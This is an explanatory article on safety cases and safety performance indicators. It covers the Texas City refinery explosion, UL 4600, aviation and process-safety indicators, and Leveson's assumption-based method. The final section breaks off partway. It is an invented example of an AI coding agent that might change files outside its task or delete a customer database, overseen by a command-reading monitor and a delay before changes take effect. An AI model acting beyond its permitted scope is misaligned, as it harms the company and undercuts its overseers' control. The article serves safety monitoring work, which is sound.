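# Safety performance indicators and failure precursors: early warning of losses in deployed systems

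## Safety cases, losses and the events that come before them

Before a reactor, a refinery or a driverless car goes into use, someone usually has to explain why it is safe enough. A safety case is that explanation, written as an argument with evidence. A safety performance indicator is a metric with a threshold, measured while the system runs, that shows when a statement in the argument is no longer true. A failure precursor is an event or condition that takes a system part of the way to a serious accident. People collect both to get warning of an accident while they can still prevent it.

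Counting accidents gives little warning, because serious ones are rare. A plant can run for twenty years without an explosion while becoming more dangerous every year.

### The basic terms

A pan of hot oil on a kitchen stove illustrates the vocabulary. The *loss event* is the outcome that must not happen, here a fire that injures someone in the house. The oil is a *hazard*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a "potential source of harm". It is a hazard every time someone fries chips, even though it almost never causes harm.

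Suppose the cook goes to answer the phone and the oil begins to smoke. This is an *incident*, an unplanned event that bears on safety, whether or not it does harm. If the oil catches fire and the cook gets a lid on it in time, the incident is also a *near miss*, because it could have become the loss event but did not. The lid is a *barrier*, a safeguard that stops a path to the loss event or limits its effects. The smoke alarm and a closed kitchen door are also barriers.

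A *precursor* is an event or condition that completes part of a known path to the loss event. The smoking oil is a precursor, and so is a flat battery in the smoke alarm. The battery may have been flat for a year, leaving one barrier missing, but nobody would report it as a near miss because nothing happened.

*Exposure* is the amount of operation over which someone counts events. If two households each had one pan fire last year, but one fries every day and the other once a month, their rates are 1 fire in 365 uses and 1 in 12. The second household's rate is about thirty times higher, though one fire each is very little evidence. For larger systems, the unit might be kilometres driven, flights, or sessions of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own).

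### What a safety case contains

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) follows a British military standard in defining a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument consists of claims that must be true for it to hold. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that the top claim must concern outcomes. The writers of a safety case must explain why the results are enough to a reader who starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so a file of test results or a checklist of good practice is not a safety case by itself.

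Here is a small invented case for an automated car that drives in town at up to 50 km/h:

- Claim: the vehicle avoids pedestrians.
  - Claim: it detects them at least 25 metres away. Evidence: track tests and recorded drives.
  - Claim: it brakes to a stop within 25 metres. Evidence: brake tests and measurements of the computer's reaction time.

The argument joins the lower claims to the top one. Here, the argument is that a car that detects a person 25 metres ahead and can stop within 25 metres will not hit that person. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second. If the computer takes half a second to react, the car travels 6.9 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then takes v²/2a = 13.9²/14, or 13.8 metres. The total is 20.7 metres, which leaves about 4 metres to spare.

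After the car goes on sale, a software update improves its recognition of cyclists but lengthens its reaction time to 0.9 seconds. The stopping distance becomes 26.3 metres, which makes the braking claim false, although no part has broken and the update may have passed every recognition test. The claim also fails if the company expands to a rainier city, where a wet road allows a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared and the car needs 31 metres to stop even with its original software.

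Safeguards can also weaken gradually. The detection claim may depend on technicians cleaning the cameras every night. Nothing bad happens when they skip a night, so they end up cleaning only weekly, and the detection range drops to 20 metres, which is too short for the car to stop even on a dry road. Some claims in the safety case were already false on the day of release. The tests were designed on the assumption that pedestrians are in plain view from 25 metres, but children step out from between parked vans 10 metres away.

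An author can anticipate some of this by giving the case an expiry condition. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a case for an AI system allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus a stated amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new case. An expiry condition only covers changes that the author foresaw, so it would miss the parked vans. To catch those, somebody has to measure what happens on the road and compare it with the claims.

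Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and they cite engineers who think the method creates false assurance. Feakins and colleagues, who defend the method, use the term "paper safety" for a case that only rubber-stamps a decision. A safety case seems especially open to that criticism if nobody checks it against how the system performs in operation.

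### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts losses or incidents that have already happened, such as injuries, leaks or pan fires. A leading indicator, such as the share of months in which someone tested the smoke alarm, is meant to change before a loss event.

Safety researchers have argued for years over the boundary between leading and lagging indicators, which is less clear than the names suggest. Sultana, Andersen and Haugen review the dispute in *Identifying safety indicators for safety performance measurement using system engineering approach*. One of their examples is a barrier that fails a test. The failure is a lagging indicator for the barrier, which has already stopped working, and a leading indicator for the accident that the barrier was there to prevent. A count of near misses is also both, because it records past incidents but may warn of a loss. Andrew Hopkins,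 a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, concluded that in process safety the distinction has no clear meaning and is of little value, and several authors have dropped it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive kept it and recommends using both kinds of indicator together, which it calls "dual assurance".

Whether an indicator tracks the right kind of loss matters more. The best-known example of one that tracked the wrong kind comes from an oil refinery.

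### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre distillation tower while none flowed out. The tower's level gauge covered only a short span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid had reached 48 metres, but the control system showed 2.4 metres, according to the 2007 report of the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid spilled into the overhead pipe, relief valves opened, and liquid erupted from a vent stack that had no flare to burn off escaping vapour. The vapour ignited at 1:20. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers, and injured 180.

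The precursors included eight earlier serious incidents in which the same stack released flammable material. Three of these appeared in no BP database, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour.

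BP's managers were watching the injury rate, which is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly what 100 people work in a year. BP's version counted a death the same as an injury. In July 2004 the site reported its "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business. Three workers died there that year. Losses of containment, which are unplanned escapes of material from pipes and vessels, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same two years, the share of process-safety repairs and other follow-up tasks that the site closed fell from 95 to 79 per cent, against a target of 90.

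A business plan for the Texas City refinery, dated 15 March 2005, contained a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the site's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever. The explosion happened less than a week later. One BP vice-president told the CSB that executives had considered intervening at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved. The injury rate was therefore worse than uninformative, because executives took its improvement as a reason to leave the site alone.

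At the CSB's urging, BP set up an outside inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker. The panel examined all five of BP's US refineries and found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its control of major hazards was acceptable.

The panel's explanation depends on the difference between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time and which guards, training and protective equipment can largely prevent. Process safety concerns leaks, over-pressure, corrosion and failed instruments, and it depends on many controls working together across a plant. A campaign about handrails will lower the injury rate but won't fix a corroded pipe. This difference is also a reason to be cautious about the accident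 triangle, the old idea that minor and major accidents occur in a steady ratio. Sultana and colleagues note that the frequency of small accidents is informative about large ones only if both belong to the same population.

Evidence from five refineries owned by one company cannot establish how injury rates and explosions relate in general, and the panel's remit excluded finding the root causes of the Texas City explosion. But that one explosion is enough to refute the claim that a good injury rate guarantees control of major hazards.

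BP's injury rate was misleading because it counted events that do not lead to explosions. Losses of containment had risen by half in two years, but BP did not use that number to manage safety, even though it collected it. The CSB compared relying on lagging indicators alone to driving with one's eyes on the rear-view mirror. The comparison is fair, but it can suggest that BP's mistake was to look backwards, when losses of containment are also a lagging indicator.

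The panel also described how safeguards decay during quiet years, when "people can forget to be afraid." Staff forget what a control was for, come to accept deviations from procedure, and rely on how they did things last time.

### From nuclear power to AI developers

According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Other industries adopted it after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older approach, in which designers followed fixed rules and regulators equated compliance with safety. The development of indicators was partly separate. Nuclear operators founded a world association after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and by 1990 it had a standard set of ten performance indicators. The oil and chemical industries had no equivalent for process safety when BP's Texas City refinery exploded in 2005. The CSB's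 *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* recounts that the American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010, with four tiers of leading and lagging indicators. Under aviation's safety management systems, airlines set and track indicators and targets for their own operations. Developers of automated vehicles then combined the two by tying each indicator to a particular claim in a safety case.

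Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, turned to safety cases around 2024. AISI noted that year that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both written some form of safety case into their policies for more dangerous future models, but it thought a full case could not yet be written for systems much more advanced than those of the time. The simplest argument then available, called inability, was that the model cannot cause a catastrophe even if it tries, because tests show that it lacks the skills. This argument weakens as models become more capable. In 2025 two international documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, also took up safety cases.

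By late 2026 the practice had moved closer to everyday decisions. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out barriers for each stage of a model's life: sealed-off test environments during research, behaviour tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse after release. In a safety case, a developer would have to argue that these barriers are enough.

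Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, object that most AI safety cases are made only at the point of release and rest mainly on testing having found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are a small part of the argument. In their tradition, the author starts the safety case at the design stage and keeps it up to date until the system is scrapped. OpenAI's September guidelines address some of these objections, since they apply during training and cover the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves, though OpenAI still describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

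## What makes a metric a safety performance indicator

The usual definition of a safety performance indicator (SPI) for automated vehicles comes from work on ANSI/UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. In 2021 the standard described SPIs only as performance metrics specifically related to safety, so people could call almost any number that sounded relevant an SPI. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, proposed a narrower definition in which an SPI is a "metric supported by evidence" together with a threshold, and comparing the two serves to "condition a claim in a safety case". Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, quote this wording as that of the standard's 2023 edition.

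The *metric* can describe the vehicle or the people who build and maintain it. Koopman and Kane's examples include incidents per million kilometres, maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs and significant defects per thousand lines of code. *Evidence* means measured values, so a failure rate that an engineer has only calculated does not qualify. The comparison with the *threshold* can be of any complexity, but its result must be true or false. The *claim* is the statement in the safety case that the comparison tests. When the result is false, the SPI is in violation.

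### Ride smoothness and missed detections

Koopman and Kane class smooth cornering as a key performance indicator (KPI), an ordinary measure of how well a product does its job. Passengers like it, and a company may well set a target for it. But sloppy steering may or may not correlate with crashes, and no claim in the safety case depends on how smoothly the car corners.

A similar number could be an SPI in a different vehicle. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) lists an accident in Ohio in which a low-speed shuttle made an emergency stop for a false alarm and injured a passenger. The safety case for such a shuttle should include the claim that its braking does not hurt the people on board, and a limit on how sharply it brakes would test that claim.

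"Camera 1 misses 1 per cent of pedestrians" is not an SPI because it lacks a threshold, and nobody can choose one without knowing what other sensors the car has. Suppose the safety case contains a claim that the car overlooks at most 1 pedestrian in 2,000. If the camera is the only sensor, a 1 per cent miss rate is twenty times too high. If the car also has a laser scanner that misses 2 per cent, and the two sensors err independently, both miss the same person in 0.02 per cent of cases, or 1 in 5,000. The camera could then miss up to 2.5 per cent before the claim failed. "Camera 1 misses no more than 2.5 per cent of pedestrians", measured on the road and attached to that claim, is an SPI. Because the calculation assumes independent errors, and fog could make both sensors miss the same person, the case also needs an SPI for how often they fail together. Koopman's list of example SPIs includes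 one of this kind.

According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the voting draft of UL 4600 requires developers to support a claim that perception works acceptably with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. But UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk, as UL's *Intent and key principles* explains, so developers choose their own thresholds.

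Developers also decide what goes into the safety case. Koopman and Kane accept that, under the standard, anything missing from the safety case is by definition unrelated to safety. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped when they met a situation they could not handle, and obstructed emergency crews. The cars were avoiding a crash, so a developer who thought of safety only as avoiding crashes would have had no claim in the safety case that this behaviour violated. The time a stopped car spent blocking a fire engine would then have been at most a KPI rather than an SPI.

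### What a violation proves

A violated SPI shows that its claim is false, but meeting the SPI does not prove the claim true. In the pedestrian case, the claim is that the car detects people at least 25 metres away. The metric could be the share of detected pedestrians whom the car first detects at a shorter distance, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. A share of 1 in 100 would show that the claim is false. The claim may still be false when the share is zero, because the metric leaves out pedestrians whom the car never detects.

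The claim implies that the metric will stay within its threshold, so a breach refutes the claim, but staying within the threshold does not prove it. Ratiu and colleagues add that a large safety case has too many claims for engineers to give each one an SPI, so an unmeasured claim can be false even when every SPI is satisfied.

A long run without violations should still count as evidence that an SPI holds. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, offer a way to calculate how much. They simulated a car that looks for traffic cones at roadworks. Their program examines ten frames at a time and counts a frame as bad if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. With *r* good frames and *s* bad ones, belief that the SPI holds is r/(r+s+2), disbelief is s/(r+s+2), and uncertainty is 2/(r+s+2).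 Ten good frames therefore give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

The program then combines this result with the developers' confidence in the claim before release. If it only added up successes and failures, a few new failures would barely lower that confidence. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7 per cent. If ten bad frames in a row counted as ten more misses, the rate would fall only to 95.3 per cent. Herd and colleagues therefore add a penalty that moves belief directly into disbelief when violations occur. In their simulation, belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly.

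Herd and colleagues chose this rule because it reacts quickly, and they say that it departs from standard Bayesian statistics. It is also less strict than Koopman and Kane's definition, under which a violation makes the claim false. The disagreement seems smaller given that the two approaches count different things as violations. For Herd and colleagues, a violation can be a single bad frame, whereas a threshold in Koopman and Kane's sense can already allow for some bad frames.

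### Runtime monitors and fleets

A runtime monitor is a program in the vehicle that checks for a dangerous condition and responds immediately, for instance by stopping the car. An SPI tests the safety case, and a violation means that engineers need to correct the argument or the system. One event can both trigger a runtime monitor and violate an SPI, as Koopman and Kane note, but many SPI violations require no action by the individual vehicle.

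A monitor can work perfectly while an SPI is in violation. Suppose a car has two computers, and a monitor that hands control to the other when one crashes. The safety case assumes that each computer crashes once a year. If each in fact crashes once a day, the monitor may still hand over correctly every time, and the passengers notice nothing. But if the crashes are independent, how often both computers are down together grows with the square of the crash rate, so crashes that are 365 times as frequent make double failures about 133,000 times as frequent. An SPI that counts handovers would reveal the false assumption long before both computers failed at once.

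Some violations cannot be detected from one car's data. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget that allows 1 incident of a particular type per 100 million kilometres. A robotaxi that covers 100,000 kilometres a year would take a thousand years to drive that far. If it has one such incident, engineers cannot tell from its records alone whether this was the one the budget allowed or part of a trend, so they have to look at the history of the whole fleet. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) makes a similar distinction for aircraft, between assessing risk during one taxi run and revising the estimate over many runs.

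### SPIs on the claim tree

Koopman marks both lagging and leading metrics on a diagram of a safety case's claims. Lagging SPIs belong near the top, because the top claims concern outcomes such as collisions. Leading SPIs belong lower down, with the claims about components and routines that are supposed to prevent those outcomes. The pedestrian case might have these four, with invented thresholds except for the reaction time:

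| Claim | Metric | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle avoids pedestrians | Collisions with pedestrians | 1 per 100 million km | Lagging |
| It detects them at least 25 metres away | Detected pedestrians first noticed at a shorter distance | 1 in 10,000 | Leading |
| It brakes to a stop within 25 metres | Average reaction time of the computer | 0.8 seconds | Leading |
| Technicians clean the cameras every night | Nights missed | 1 in 100 | Leading |

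The reaction-time threshold follows from the argument. At 50 km/h on a dry road, braking takes 13.8 of the 25 metres, which leaves 11.2 metres, or 0.8 seconds, for the computer to react. The software update that lengthened the reaction time to 0.9 seconds would have violated this SPI on its first day, probably before the car had hit anyone. On the wet road, braking takes 24.2 metres and the computer would have to react in 0.06 seconds, so the developer would need a lower speed limit for rain.

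Ratiu and colleagues expect violations low in the tree to be more common and less severe than violations near the top, because other safeguards and safety margins usually stop a local fault from causing a loss. A slow computer, for example, hurts someone only if a pedestrian is in the way at that moment. The lower SPIs are therefore useful for warning, because they produce data while collisions are still rare. Ratiu and colleagues still treat each violation as a latent defect in the safety case and want engineers to look for its cause.

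The top SPI can be in violation while all the lower ones are satisfied. For example, if the people measuring detection distance counted only pedestrians in plain view, the car could detect everyone it was supposed to, brake on time and still hit a child who steps out from between parked vans 10 metres ahead. The argument that connects the lower claims to the top one is then wrong. Ratiu and colleagues propose meta-SPIs, which check the set of SPIs itself, to look for this pattern.

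### What UL 4600 requires

According to Ratiu and colleagues, Clause 16.1.1 of the standard makes SPIs a mandatory part of the safety case. A note in the same chapter rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends comparing predictions from the leading metrics with later results from the lagging metrics, and recalibrating the leading metrics accordingly.

Another note requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration that produced it, such as a software version. Suppose half a fleet runs the old software, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and the other half runs the update, with a reaction time of 0.9 seconds. The fleet average of 0.7 seconds satisfies the threshold even though half the cars violate it. When developers assess the safety impact of a software update, they must also consider whether the SPIs themselves need updating. A new laser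 scanner, for example, would change how many pedestrians the camera can safely miss. Further clauses cover collecting the violations and the metric data, and using them to improve the vehicle.

An independent assessor has to examine the safety case, but Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the assessor can come from inside the company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. A developer could probably pass such an audit with thresholds that are too lenient.

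The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which UL Standards & Engagement announced in March 2023 in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The American National Standards Institute's online store still listed it as the most recent edition in June 2026, although Koopman had expected an update every year or two.

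### The aviation meaning

Aviation used the term first, and more loosely. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, defines an SPI as a "data-based parameter used for monitoring and assessing safety performance", as AeroSafety World's *Indicating Safety Performance* (2018) reports. ICAO defines the target separately, and its definition of an SPI does not mention a claim. An aviation SPI belongs to a safety management system, the routine an airline, airport or national authority uses to track and deal with hazards. NATA (2020), a US trade association, draws on ICAO's manual for the example of a country that wants to halve its runway excursions in three years, so it tracks excursions per million departures.

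Airlines and authorities can set alert levels from an indicator's past values. The training slides *Safety Performance Measurement* present a method that sets them at one, two and three standard deviations above the previous period's average. If an airline averaged 0.20 incidents per thousand flight hours with a standard deviation of 0.05, its alert levels would be 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. These levels can detect a rise in the incident rate, but not a rate that has always been too high. A threshold derived from a claim would detect such a rate immediately.

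The aviation definition can be used without first writing a safety case. It also lets organisations share measures, and ICAO's *Indicator Catalogue* offers a common set to governments and industry. Verstraeten, Roelen and Speijker (2014), in *Safety performance indicators for system of organizations in aviation*, drafted indicators for how well separate organisations work together, which the safety case for one aircraft might well leave out. They want any indicator to be associated with the probability of an accident, but concede that researchers still have to establish this for their leading indicators. For an SPI in Koopman and Kane's sense, the safety case at least contains an argument for that association, which others can examine, and a violation shows which claim has failed. Koopman and Kane call their definition a superset of aviation's because it includes design and technical metrics.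 It does admit more kinds of metric, but it also requires each one to have a threshold and a claim, so runway excursions per million departures would not qualify without them.

Denney and Pai, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, combine the two approaches. They accept that an SPI can show which claim has failed, but say it does not show how much more dangerous the system has become. They therefore attach indicators to barriers and events in a risk model as well as to claims. Their example is an aircraft that taxis itself along a runway, using a camera and a neural network to stay near the centreline. One barrier disengages the network when it goes wrong, and in 32 invented tests it works 24 times. The SPI allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi runs. This threshold is unreliable because a barrier that still worked 75 per cent of the time would violate it in about 47 per cent of 10-run samples.

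In the example, operators then delay the disengagement so that aircraft clear the runway sooner, and the barrier fails in 4 of 10 runs. When Denney and Pai add this result to the risk model, the estimated probability of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. If the operators also relax the emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the original figure. It could rise this much before any aircraft has run off the runway.

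## Choosing indicators from claims, barriers and assumptions

Most systems produce more data than anyone will read, so engineers have to choose what to measure. NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Leveson points out that none of them helped predict the loss (*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, 2015). Engineers can narrow the choice by starting from the claims in the safety case, the barriers meant to stop an accident, or the assumptions the designers made.

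### Starting from claims

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) proposes that engineers go through the safety case before release and ask what could defeat each element in operation. They write each answer down as a "challenge claim", decide what evidence would show that it is true, and then specify what to monitor, how to measure it, and what value acts as the trigger.

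Hawkins and Ryan Conmy apply this to the part of a driverless car's safety case that concerns object detection. Here are four of their challenges, slightly simplified:

| Claim | What would defeat it | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software meets its detection requirement | It does worse on the road | Pedestrians missed per 1,000 miles, across the fleet | 10 per cent above the rate in tests |
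| The tests cover the conditions the car will meet | Conditions on the road differ | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the tests |
| The test vehicle represents the cars on the road | Someone changes the hardware | Change reports | Any modification |
| The software went through a sound development process | The car runs different software | Software version | Any unapproved version |

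Measuring the rate of missed pedestrians takes a lot of driving, but one car can report an unapproved software version on its first day.

The 10 per cent trigger is stricter than the safety requirement because, in the example, the software did much better in tests than it had to. Suppose the requirement allows 5 misses per 1,000 miles and the tests found 2, which puts the trigger at 2.2. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 still meets the requirement, but the test results no longer match how the cars perform, and engineers would want to know why before the rate reaches 5. The rate has to be measured across a whole fleet because, even if the true rate is still 2, a single car will record three or more misses in about a third of its 1,000-mile periods by chance.

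This method covers only the challenges that somebody thinks of. The image monitor in the table checks light, surfaces and colours, so it would detect nothing unusual in a sunny street where parked vans hide a child. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrate the method on a simplified example and leave operational trials to later work.

### Starting from barriers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants, with the Chemical Industries Association. A team first lists what can go wrong at the plant and which barriers are in place. HSE calls the barriers "risk control systems" and includes routines such as staff training as well as equipment. For each barrier, the team defines success and chooses a lagging indicator that counts failures to achieve it. The team then identifies the parts of the barrier that must work every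 time or that tend to deteriorate, and gives each a leading indicator with a tolerance. HSE wants senior managers to set the tolerance, rather than the person whose work the indicator measures.

HSE's worked example is a storage site with 160 tanks, which hold chemicals such as petrol, acetone and sulphuric acid. One of its barriers is inspection and maintenance, and success means that no hose, valve, pipe or tank leaks unexpectedly because it has failed. The team considers five lagging and four leading indicators, and keeps three:

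- Lagging: the number of unexpected leaks from failed equipment.
- Leading: the percentage of safety-critical equipment that works to specification when inspected or tested.
- Leading: the percentage of repairs and other maintenance actions completed on time.

Many companies track the percentage of inspections done on schedule, but the team drops this indicator because the percentage of equipment that works is closer to the outcome and can't be calculated without doing the inspections. The team also drops two types of fire as indicators: those caused by faulty electrical equipment, because they are too rare to be informative, and those caused by static electricity, because investigators often cannot establish that static was the cause.

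HSE suggests comparing leading indicators with the lagging one. If the leading indicators look good and the lagging one looks bad, the barrier is probably ineffective. If the leading indicators look bad and the lagging one looks good, HSE concludes that the team is probably measuring the wrong thing, such as general induction training when safety depends on skill at one particular operation. That conclusion is risky because a lagging indicator can look good by luck. Suppose a household's smoke alarm fails every monthly test, and the lagging indicator is the number of fires in which the alarm stayed silent. That number will stay at zero until there is a fire, so by HSE's reasoning the household might decide that the monthly test was a poor indicator.

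The American Petroleum Institute's standard for refineries, API RP 754, sorts indicators by severity into four tiers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* lists the tiers as major incidents, less severe incidents, challenges to safety systems, and lapses in operating discipline. A safety system is challenged when a barrier, such as an automatic shutdown, has to act.

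The top two tiers have exact definitions, which API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) sets out. An escape of material is a Tier 1 event if it has any one of several consequences. The table gives some of them, with the Tier 2 equivalents:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a worker | Death or days away from work | Any recordable injury |
| Direct cost of fire or explosion | $100,000 | $2,500 |
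| Flammable gas released outdoors within an hour | 500 kg | 50 kg |
| Most toxic materials released outdoors within an hour | 5 kg | 0.5 kg |

These definitions include releases that hurt nobody. A large discharge from a relief valve counts as Tier 1 if liquid rains down from the vent, even if nothing ignites. If such a standard had been in force at Texas City, a large release of liquid from the vent stack would have been reportable even without a fire.

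API calculates a rate by dividing the number of events by the hours worked and multiplying by 200,000, as companies do for injuries. A refinery with three Tier 2 events in 2 million hours has a rate of 0.3. API chose hours worked partly because companies already have the figure. Hours worked are a crude measure of exposure, since an hour in the accounts office counts as much as an hour spent restarting a distillation tower.

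According to API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), the top two tiers suit public reporting, and the lower two are for internal use at each plant. Keim's slides for API show that each company defines its own lower-tier indicators. Outsiders therefore cannot compare companies on the indicators that should change first.

### Starting from assumptions

Leveson, an engineer at MIT whose research on indicators BP partly funded, argues that major accidents often happen without any simple chain of broken parts. In her model, an accident happens when people and machines fail to enforce a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Engineers list everything that helps to enforce the constraint, from software and pilots to managers and regulators. For each action that one of these controllers can take, they ask whether an accident could follow if the controller:

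- omits the action,
- takes it when it is unsafe,
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

They then work out how each of these could happen, design against it, and record what they had to assume. Leveson defines a leading indicator as a sign that one of these assumptions has failed or is weakening.

Leveson's main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that no commercial aircraft flies faster than 600 knots, so they made it work for aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed that for 20 years from 1990, traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles. Many of TCAS's calculations depend on this density limit, and traffic can exceed it without any part of TCAS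 breaking. Peak traffic density is therefore an indicator, with a threshold of 0.3.

Other assumptions concerned people. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave one of the crews opposite instructions. Safety depended on two controllers being on duty, on airlines training pilots to obey TCAS in a conflict, and on pilots doing so. But the Swiss control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time, that crew's airline had long gone without training its pilots to obey TCAS in a conflict, and nobody had checked what pilots did in practice. Inspecting the TCAS equipment would not have revealed any of these problems.

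Leveson says every indicator should be documented with the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check that assumption, and what they will do if it has failed. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA set up an independent authority to approve exceptions to safety requirements. The arrangement works only if engineers submit their requests, and they may start to avoid the authority if its reviews take too long. The time per review is therefore a leading indicator, and it can rise before anyone skips a review.

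Leveson selects for monitoring any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and ranks the indicators by how severe the resulting accident would be. She avoids estimates of probability, which can be far too low. Boeing's engineers assumed that a dangerous failure of the 787's lithium-ion batteries would happen once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times as often.

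The lists can be long. An analysis of NASA's new authority produced 250 risks, although Leveson says most did not need continual checking. In a trial Leveson describes, Dokas and colleagues used an extension of her method at a drinking-water plant and found 43 warning signs. The staff were already using 6 of them and adopted 14 signs into the plant's safety system. The method evidently produced signs that experienced staff considered worth watching, but the trial did not test whether those signs come before contaminated water.

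### What each starting point misses

At Texas City, the three starting points would have led to different indicators, though hindsight makes all of them look easy to find. Engineers who started from claims might have written that operators always know the level in the tower. Liquid commonly rose above the gauge's range during startups, which would have contradicted that claim. Engineers who started from barriers would have tested the high-level alarm and counted releases from the vent stack. Those who started from assumptions would have asked who was supposed to be near the stack during a startup, and might have noticed the trailers nearby.

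Starting from claims gives each indicator a clear meaning, but it requires a safety case and inherits that case's gaps. Starting from barriers is simpler and works without a full written argument, but every barrier indicator can look good while a hazard has no barrier. Starting from assumptions covers management and the outside world, which the other two methods can easily neglect, but it often doesn't establish how large a change matters. Leveson, for example, would investigate if NASA's reviews became significantly slower, but she gives no number of days.

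The methods also overlap, because a careful safety case states its assumptions and describes its barriers. A developer with a safety case could reasonably start from the claims and use the other two methods to look for gaps.

### Which indicators to keep

All three methods produce more candidate indicators than anyone can track. HSE's example allows one lagging and at most two leading indicators per barrier, because busy managers lose interest in a long list. Four tests help to choose among the candidates.

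An indicator should be observable. HSE suggests asking, "would you know when this had happened?" Without another source of information, a car cannot count the pedestrians it fails to detect.

An indicator should count events that happen often enough to compare one year with the next. An event that happens once in ten years is too rare for this, but a plant that runs hundreds of equipment tests can compare how many failed each year.

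An indicator should change early enough to act on, and how early that is depends on who or what has to act. A pressure reading that rises one minute before a tank bursts can trigger an automatic valve in time, but it doesn't help a manager who reads a monthly report.

An indicator should be hard to satisfy unless the system is safe. At Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, a refrigeration unit was supposed to keep a toxic chemical cold. Leveson reports that when the plant turned the unit off, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. The alarm then stayed silent as the chemical warmed, and in 1984 the chemical leaked over the city. People can also manipulate a good indicator, especially if their bonuses depend on it.

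These tests often conflict. Early, frequent events such as overdue repairs tend to be less closely connected to a loss than rare events such as major leaks, which is a good reason to keep indicators at several levels of the safety case.

### A worked example: an AI coding agent

This example and its numbers are invented. A company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. An engineer gives the agent a task and a list of the files it may change, and the agent edits files and runs commands on its own. The company runs 20,000 sessions a week, or about a million a year.

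The top claim is that the agent changes nothing outside its task, and the company sets the limit at one such change per million sessions. Deleting a customer database or tidying up a colleague's file would count. At that limit the company expects about one a year, so counting these changes gives almost no warning.

The engineers therefore ask what would have to go wrong. The agent would need write access to something outside its task, and it would have to try to use that access. The company also has a monitor, a second program that reads every command, and a system that holds each change for 10 seconds before carrying it out. The monitor would have to miss the attempt, or the company would have to halt the session too late. This gives four sub-claims:

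| Sub-claim | Metric | Threshold | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions: the agent can write only to files on its list | Sessions with wider write access | At most 1 in 100 | 20,000 sessions a week |
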